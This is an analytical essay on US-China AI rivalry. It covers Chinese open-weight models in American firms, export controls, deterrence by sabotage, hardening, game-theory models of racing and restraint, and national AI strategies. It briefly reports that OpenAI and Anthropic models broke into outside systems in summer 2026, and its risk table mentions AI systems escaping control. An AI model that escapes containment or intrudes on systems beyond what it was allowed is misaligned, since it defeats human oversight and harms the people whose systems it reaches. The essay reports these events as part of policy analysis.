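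The US government can more easily restrict what Americans sell to China than what they download from it. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the findings of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives many of the details.

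Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The chairmen accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

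*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Those giving the warning compare the situation to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American phone networks, which led Congress to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. The companies' own evidence is less alarming, since a model is usually much easier to replace than physical network equipment. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

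Finding the Chinese models in use may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised it. Because the weights are free, spending figures don't show who uses them. The chairmen want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

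The dependence is mutual. Chinese developers have distilled American models, and American firms sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The chairmen partly concede the point about cost, acknowledging that no American open-weight model yet matches Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

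The United States and China could separate their AI sectors further, but this would have drawbacks and would do little about misuse. American purchasing rules would not have stopped the attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also states that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Its main example is GLM-5.3, which matched an American model announced about five months earlier. The gap had therefore hardly closed, but the American model was so capable that a five-month delay no longer felt safe.

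### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed what he called an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep rivals from getting the same resources. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until their best option was to stop competing and accept the benefits.

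Allied countries already restrict some of China's access to chip-making equipment. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and the Netherlands has kept it from shipping these to China since 2019. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also tightened controls on less advanced equipment, in line with American policy. The United States could not have restricted China's access so thoroughly on its own, because much of the best equipment is not American. Allies can also cooperate on defence, as in Project Glasswing, which operated across 15 countries.

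Allies may reasonably doubt that the strongest member of a coalition will share its AI models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos, without waiting for a coalition to discuss it. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it was still limiting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A country that might suddenly lose access has a reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

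The more fundamental objection is that China would see a coalition seeking military superiority as a threat and speed up its own AI work. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race. They add that the United States could lose it.

Supporters can reply that China may race whatever the democracies do, and that holding back would then only give it the lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think one side's choices affect the other's. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Amodei's plan ends with adversaries accepting a bargain, so it still needs China's agreement, but later, when the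 coalition hopes to get better terms.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that the major powers are already in roughly this position.

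States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The attack took place without a treaty and did not lead to a war. But Iran kept enriching uranium, so the case is stronger evidence that sabotage can delay a project than that the threat of sabotage deters one.

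The main weakness of threatening to strike a rival's AI projects is that a government has to know when the rival is close to a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A government could therefore strike an ordinary commercial project or miss the dangerous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the possible catastrophes of an AI race, but they also think carefully designed deterrence might help prevent the race.

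To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and be transparent enough for rivals to see that a project is harmless. These measures would reduce the danger, but most of them need some understanding with Beijing.

Deterrence also fits badly with the two strategies above. If export controls and an allied coalition gave the United States an overwhelming lead, China would have more reason to attack American data centres. The threat of sabotage would also do little to deter a criminal with a downloaded model. For such cases, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping chips and powerful models from terrorists and rogue states, which would require China's help.

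### Making societies harder to attack

Hardening means reducing the damage an attack can do, whoever carries it out. It includes fixing software, dividing networks so that one stolen password doesn't give access to everything, keeping backups, and stockpiling medicines and protective equipment against biological attack. Some of these measures protect only the country that pays for them. But when one company repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the repair benefits, including people in China.

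Defenders made good use of AI in 2026. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in a speech in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

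Three weeks later the NCSC did report a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed this largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These findings are compatible because the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Most of the victims could presumably have protected themselves with measures security experts have recommended for years.

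Attackers may still gain more from AI than defenders do. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. Attackers can let an AI agent act without approval because they lose little if it crashes a server. A hospital that lets an agent rearrange its network could stop its own operations, so someone has to approve each change.

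Defenders get stronger models months before attackers do, and they know their own networks. That should be enough against most of the attacks seen in 2026, but it may not be once attackers can download a model with an ability like the one AISI found in December. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and that the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their resilience now. The median run cost $168. At that price attackers can afford to try thousands of targets, and small organisations with no security staff will struggle to keep up.

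### What is left for China to do

Together, the four strategies reduce the danger from hacking the most, mainly because defenders can fix software before a dangerous ability spreads. They reduce the danger from military accidents the least, because outsiders cannot correct a mistake inside a Chinese command centre and some of the strategies could make a mistake more likely. Most of what the strategies cannot do requires China's participation. China could participate without signing anything, but other countries would then have little assurance that it would continue.

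| Risk | Export controls | Allied coalition | Deterrence | Hardening | What only China can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Delay dangerous downloadable models by some months | Spreads fixes and early access among members | Has little effect on criminals | Helps most against hacking, less against biological attack | Test open-weight models and hold back dangerous ones; pursue offenders on its territory |
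| Loss of control | Limit how many powerful systems China can run | Lets members share safety methods and shut down servers on their own territory | May discourage a reckless project if rivals can detect it | Makes it harder for an escaped system to spread | Contain its own systems and warn others of an escape |
| Military accident | Slow some military AI but may add to mistrust | Lets members compare warnings before they respond | Discourages deliberate attack but creates new ways to escalate by mistake | Protects command networks from intrusion | Keep people in charge of its weapons and explain ambiguous events |
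| Unsafe haste | Give American developers time that they may or may not spend on testing | Could apply one testing standard to all members | May discourage a dash for dominance | Limits the harm from a badly tested model | Restrain its own developers, above all once the American lead has gone |

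## Why rivals who share a danger may still race

The United States and China could each restrain their own AI developers, and both might be safer if they did, but neither may want to go first. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting a higher chance of disaster to get ahead. Political scientists explained why states take such risks long before AI was a concern, and game theory helps show which beliefs about AI lead to racing.

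### Defences that look like threats

In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how states that want only to be safe can end up arming against each other. No world government protects a state, so it arms for its own defence. Its neighbours can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and the first state may end up no safer than before.

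Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for defence look like preparations for attack. A fortress worries neighbouring states less than a tank division does because it can't be used to invade them.

AI is close to the worst case because a model that finds software flaws for the people who repair them can find the same flaws for attackers, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is running. Export controls are similarly ambiguous. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Washington presents them as protection for its own security, while Beijing complains that they are an attempt to hold back Chinese development. The controls give China more reason to build its own chips, which American officials can take as proof that it means to overtake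 the United States.

This explanation assumes that both states mainly want safety. If one wants to dominate the other, the other's fear is justified and reassurance will not help.

### A deal that gives the rival more

States may also refuse a deal that would benefit them because it would benefit a rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988). He thought that states care about relative gains because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed the idea in a formula:

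satisfaction = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here k is how much the state minds a gap, and Grieco expected it to be larger between adversaries than between allies.

Suppose the United States and China consider sharing methods for making open-weight models harder to misuse. The United States would gain 4 units of security and China 7, because Chinese companies publish more of these models. Let k be the weight Washington gives to the 3-unit gap between the two gains. If k is 1, American satisfaction is 4 − 3 = 1, and Washington accepts. If k is 2, American satisfaction is 4 − 6 = −2, and Washington refuses a deal that would have made Americans safer. China could change that by offering a concession worth 1 unit, which would make the gains 5 and 6 and raise American satisfaction to 5 − 2 = 3.

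Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two states. Suppose the United States gains 4 from a deal, its partner gains 7, and a third country stays out and gains nothing. The two competitors gain 3.5 on average, so the United States moves ahead if it compares itself with that average. Snidal's argument is less reassuring for frontier AI than for trade, because American officials mostly compare the United States with one country.

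Robert Powell, also in 1991, argued that a gap in gains matters only if the rival can use it later, above all by force. If China could turn its extra gain into a loss of 20 units for the United States, Washington should still accept the 4 units if it thinks the chance of that loss is below 20%. When war would be too damaging for the attacker, that chance is small and cooperation becomes easier.

The incentive to race on AI depends heavily on whether the leading country could use its lead to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. A country might need AI many generations better than its rival's, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project before then. But they accept that the question is open. If AI systems began to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow very quickly.

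### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory reduces the problem to a choice for each state between holding back and racing. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second its value to China. The prisoner's dilemma, with numbers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the case for racing, looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
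|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the United States races whatever it expects China to do, and China reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

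The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a hare, which is a smaller meal, but then the others lose the stag.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, each state prefers to hold back if the other does. But a state that holds back alone gets nothing, so mutual racing is also stable. With these numbers, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Jervis, who used both games in his article, pointed out that cooperation becomes more likely when being cheated does less harm. If holding back alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one in three.

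The prisoner's dilemma fits AI if leaders believe that racing alone is better than both sides holding back, even allowing for the danger. They would have to think that AI will give the winner great and lasting power, and that a country racing alone would probably keep its systems under control. The stag hunt fits if they think racing is so dangerous, or winning worth so little, that they would rather not race unless the other side does. If they think the danger is greater still, they will hold back even when the other side races, and no deal is needed.

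Both states can accept that a mutual race is worse than mutual restraint and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Agreement between Washington and Beijing that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough, because each must also believe that racing would be dangerous even if the other held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the first table is wrong about AI. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only just true on their numbers, because racing alone and mutual restraint are now both worth 3. A state still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. The value of racing alone has to fall a little further before the game becomes a stag hunt.

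### From cutting corners to a problem of trust

"Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first well-known formal model of an AI race. It was circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams with different abilities compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, to 1, which removes the risk. The chosen level is subtracted from the team's speed. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, to 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

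Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can overtake by being more than 0.2 less safe than the leader. If enmity is 1, the follower will accept any risk to do so, and the leader can be sure of staying ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the follower gives up sooner, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

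Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can also make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, giving the teams more information can have the same effect, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut corners.

One model of an AI race never treats a disaster as worse than a rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow it to be much worse. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can either pause or accept a 15% chance of catastrophe by racing. The result depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues credit Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, among others, with moving the debate from the prisoner's dilemma towards a "trust dilemma".

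Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If both fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will take advantage of it, as in the stag hunt. In the fourth situation, the leader may pause because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the follower races because it sees an opportunity to catch up.

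The United States leads China by only a few months, so China has a reason to use an American pause to catch up. Building trust would not remove that reason. For China to pause too, its leaders would have to fear a catastrophe more than they do now or expect something in return.

Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but think they are improving as more people worry about losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But public concern doesn't guarantee that leaders will share it, especially where they don't face competitive elections. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

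States and companies can also adjust their speed as they go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI advances beyond what that research can make safe. "Pacing" means slowing AI development enough to keep it level with safety, without stopping it.

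In a hypothetical example, the companies' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. In the simplest version of the model, both are better off pacing once racing carries more than about a 5% annual risk of disaster, because that risk outweighs the extra growth. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low and pace when it is high. At risks in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. They think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

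In the newer model, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the earlier model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which information increased the danger. But teams in that model choose their safety levels only once, so a team that discovers a close rival cannot respond later to what that rival does. When rivals can respond, seeing each other's progress helps to deter cheating. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so the newer model is probably the better guide to a lasting agreement, though the older one may describe a final sprint quite well.

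### When keeping a deal is rational

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out when one of two rivals that have agreed to restrain AI would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The paper's wider subject is a proposed type of AI chip that could prove how its owner had used it.

They give the outcome in which both sides keep the deal a value of 1. If one side cheats, the other eventually finds out and an open race begins. Losing that race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Keeping the deal is then better than cheating if:

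value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the cheat wins < 1

If keeping a deal is worth 1 to a state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, then a state with a 60% chance of winning by cheating can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81 from it. This is less than 1, so the state keeps the deal. If its chance of winning is 80%, cheating is worth 1.08 and the state breaks the deal. Cheating becomes the better choice when the chance of winning is above about 74%.

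The next table gives that tipping point under other assumptions. A state keeps the deal as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below the figure shown.

| Value of winning | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Always keeps it |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Gains nothing even if certain to win |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

A cheat discovered at once would have roughly an even chance of winning the race that followed, so even instant detection would not save a deal with a tipping point below 50%. With a higher tipping point, a lot depends on how quickly the other side detects cheating. If each month of undetected cheating adds 5 percentage points to the cheat's chance, detection within a little under five months would save a deal with a tipping point of 74%, while a deal with a tipping point of 56% would need detection within about one month.

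Aarne and Petrie base their 10% chance of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that valued every extra piece of territory and resources equally would put it between 2 and 10, and a state content with what it has would put it near 1. The optimistic result therefore holds only if governments are not very interested in dominance.

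One of the paper's thresholds is also wrong. The paper says the deal is safe, however likely a cheat is to win, if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. Its formula gives 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 3, the correct threshold is 67%, not 33%, so anyone relying on the printed version would think the deal much safer than it is.

The model also makes the deal look safer by giving defeat a value of 0. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead, the tipping point in the first example falls from 74% to 68%, because a state that tries to cheat and fails loses less.

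The formula can also suggest whether the leading country would join a deal. If the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning and valued victory at 1.5, it would prefer an equal agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. If the US estimate were lower, China could compensate by offering concessions that made the agreement worth more to Washington.

### People in a race experiment

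Formal models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

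Each player earned 1 point per round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race should last nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

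Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Mutual caution is therefore better once the maximum risk passes about 13%. The table shows the expected points in each group and how often people chose unsafe development after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
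|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma at maximum risks of about 13% to 52%, and a stag hunt at about 52% to 92%. Two of the three groups were therefore in a stag hunt, and in the third, always being unsafe was better for both players, so no group faced a prisoner's dilemma.

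At the 90% risk level, people chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though it was worth only 7 points if both players chose it, compared with 59 if both played safe. They may have distrusted each other, but the rules also rewarded a small amount of cheating. In a nine-round race, a player who made one unsafe move against a rival who always played safe would finish half a step ahead, with only a 10% chance of a setback. That was worth about 99 points. A real agreement could have the same weakness if a developer can win by skipping one precaution and hardly add to its own risk.

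The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

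Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. They had expected people to be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hit both sides. Members of the public playing for a few pounds may behave very differently from governments with advisers and months to think. The experiment gives some support to the idea that one side's haste encourages the other's, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be between states.

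### Companies that would slow down together

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures.

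The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not promise to slow down, but they want the option of doing so, provided their competitors do too.

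Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would secretly speed up once the others had slowed down, whereas in a stag hunt it would keep to the slowdown. Companies in either game would say they prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so their public statements don't show which game they are in. Accepting outside checks on its research would be better evidence of a company's intentions, because a company planning to cheat would have more to lose from them.

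After their models broke into outside systems that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models, according to the Center for American Progress, but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Neither introduced a formal pause to slow the race. So a company may stop briefly on its own to fix a problem with its models, even when it won't accept a longer delay that could let competitors overtake it.

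There are less generous explanations for the statement. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. The prominent signatories also work for American-owned companies, so the statement isn't evidence that Chinese developers would slow down. On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

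### When a state is not one player

The games above treat each country as one person with settled preferences. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued that government decisions often result from bargaining among officials and from the routines of large organisations. Robert Putnam wrote in 1988 that a diplomat negotiates at two tables, one with foreigners and one with people at home who can block the deal.

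In both countries, the AI race involves powerful companies as well as the government. The Center for American Progress describes two simultaneous races, one between American and Chinese developers and one among the developers within each country. A president could sincerely accept a limit and still have to stop a company, a ministry or an army from evading it. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of badly underestimating a danger, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A race can therefore begin even if most of the people involved are cautious.

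Disagreement about the risk can also break a deal that most leaders support. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, if winning is worth 1.5 and cheating has an 80% chance of success, a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% values cheating at 0.9 and keeps the deal. A successor in the same situation who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% values cheating at 1.14 and breaks the deal.

Suppose American leaders see a stag hunt, in which they prefer to cooperate as long as China does, while Chinese leaders see a prisoner's dilemma, in which they do better by racing whatever the United States does. China will race, and the Americans, once they realise this, will race too. Better evidence about the danger might prevent that if it persuaded Chinese leaders that winning alone was less attractive than they had thought.

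But two governments can also race when both see a stag hunt, if each believes that the other sees a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent may have been right about China, or China's government may have been saying much the same about the United States. In the second case, more evidence about AI's dangers would change little, since both sides would already be convinced of them. Each would need evidence that the other was willing to hold back, and some way to check that it did.

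## How the United States, Britain, Europe and smaller powers treat China and AI

Governments publish foreign policy strategies partly so that rivals will read them. Ministers can ignore these strategies and their successors can replace them, but the documents show what a government was willing to say publicly about a rival whose help it might need. They can be compared on four points: what the government calls China; whether it treats AI as an economic matter, a military one or a shared danger; which ministry leads; and which takes priority when security and cooperation conflict.

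### The United States under Biden and Trump

The Biden administration's *National Security Strategy* (2022) described China as the only rival that both wanted to "reshape the international order" and was gaining the power to do it. The administration planned to invest at home, align with allies and compete with China. It also said the two countries had to work together on climate change, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, illegal drugs, food shortages and economic stability. It did not include AI among these problems, but discussed it elsewhere as a military tool and as a technology that democracies should develop together and keep competitors from exploiting. The Commerce Department had announced its first broad controls on AI chips five days before the strategy came out.

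China had suspended climate talks that August, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In response, the strategy stated that no country should hold up work on such dangers because of other disputes, and that the United States would not abandon its principles to obtain cooperation. It included a fallback plan for pandemics but not for AI. The United States would work with every country on pandemics, and if some refused to share data, it would set higher standards with those that agreed.

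Biden nevertheless discussed AI with Xi Jinping 13 months later, and they agreed that their officials should talk about its risks. A study for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, based partly on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, finds that the administration saw technology as decisive in the rivalry with China and diplomacy as a way to prevent misunderstandings. The study has about six pages on export controls and the AI race and about one on AI safety, which probably reflects how the administration divided its effort.

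The Trump administration was blunter. Its *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins by saying that America is in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". It adds that the country with the largest AI industry and user base will set the world's standards and benefit economically and militarily, in a passage reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by the Washington think tank CNAS. Officials who believe this see a prisoner's dilemma, because they think winning alone is better than mutual restraint. The plan also compares AI to the space race, which is a less helpful precedent for its argument than it seems, because Washington and Moscow signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, in the middle of that race.

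The plan does address some serious dangers. It assigns CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that the risks in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. It also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But the United States would do all this alone or with allies. The only heading in the diplomacy chapter that mentions China is about countering its influence in international bodies. Allies could face tariffs if they supply China with what American companies are barred from selling it.

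The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published that December, drops Biden's list of problems to solve with China. It describes climate change, the first item on that list, as a "disastrous" ideology. In a section on economics, it calls the United States and China "near-peers" and calls for trade between them to be balanced and to avoid sensitive areas. It presents AI as a field in which American standards should lead the world, a military advantage to preserve and a product that wins friends in the Persian Gulf, but never as a danger that the two countries share.

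Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to lead in AI, restricted China's access to chips and pressed allies to do the same. The Carnegie Endowment study concludes that Biden's framework of competition has survived with adjustments, though it says Trump's China strategy is unclear. Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy* reports that Chinese analysts mostly see the 2025 document in a similar way, as redefining the competition rather than retreating from it.

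The larger changes were in how Washington treated its allies and what it was willing to bargain over. Biden's strategy relied on coordination among democracies, whereas Trump's offers commercial favours to countries that match American export controls. Within days of publishing his strategy, Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its better processors, to China in return for a quarter of the sales revenue. Yet in November 2026 his Commerce Department tightened access to overseas computing. That same month, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that some joint guardrails on AI were needed.

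Neither strategy reliably indicated whether the president would discuss AI risks with China. Both left the subject out, yet both presidents raised it with Xi about a year later. A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) review of the 2025 strategy thought it was as likely to be forgotten as to prove fundamental, partly because the White House had consulted so little in drafting it. The contributor also warned that a crisis over Taiwan could put great power competition back at the centre of American policy. The strategies have been a better guide to the limits of cooperation, since neither president has stopped aiming to stay ahead.

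### Britain's three pillars

Britain set out its policy in March 2023 in the *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), an update of its main foreign and security strategy. The document calls China under the Communist Party an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". It does not call China a threat, which was likely to disappoint many Conservatives, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia and China threaten to create global danger and disorder, Britain says* (2023). In his Mansion House speech the following month, Cleverly refused to sum China up in one word such as "threat", "partner" or "adversary".

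The policy had three strands, which he called pillars:

- Protect: strengthen national security wherever China's actions threaten people or prosperity, including in research and critical infrastructure.
- Align: work more closely with allies and other partners.
- Engage: deal directly with China, and cooperate where possible on problems such as climate change and global health.

Britain said more clearly than the United States which of these comes first. Where they conflict, the UK government promised, "we will always put national security first." Cleverly's example was the 5G phone network, which Britain was building in the most secure way instead of the fastest or cheapest. The second strand rested on an admission that Britain had "limited agency" to influence the Chinese Communist Party on its own.

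The strategy presented AI mainly as a British strength. The government counted Britain among the top five nations in the field and wanted to promote democratic standards for the technology against authoritarian ones. It named only climate and health as subjects for cooperation with China.

### Inviting China to Bletchley

Eight months later, Chinese officials attended the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. When the government confirmed the invitation in September 2023, Cleverly said that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI countries. He had made a similar claim about global problems in April, but had not listed AI among them. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the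 leading AI powers.

The invitation to China was awkwardly timed, because newspapers had just revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Liz Truss wrote to Sunak, her successor as prime minister, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, that nobody could expect China to keep its agreements, and that Britain should work with its allies instead.

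At the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government in effect engaged with China on the first day and aligned with its allies on the second, keeping the more sensitive work for them. On the first day, China's vice-minister of science and technology spoke at the opening, and China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed with leading AI companies on government testing of new models.

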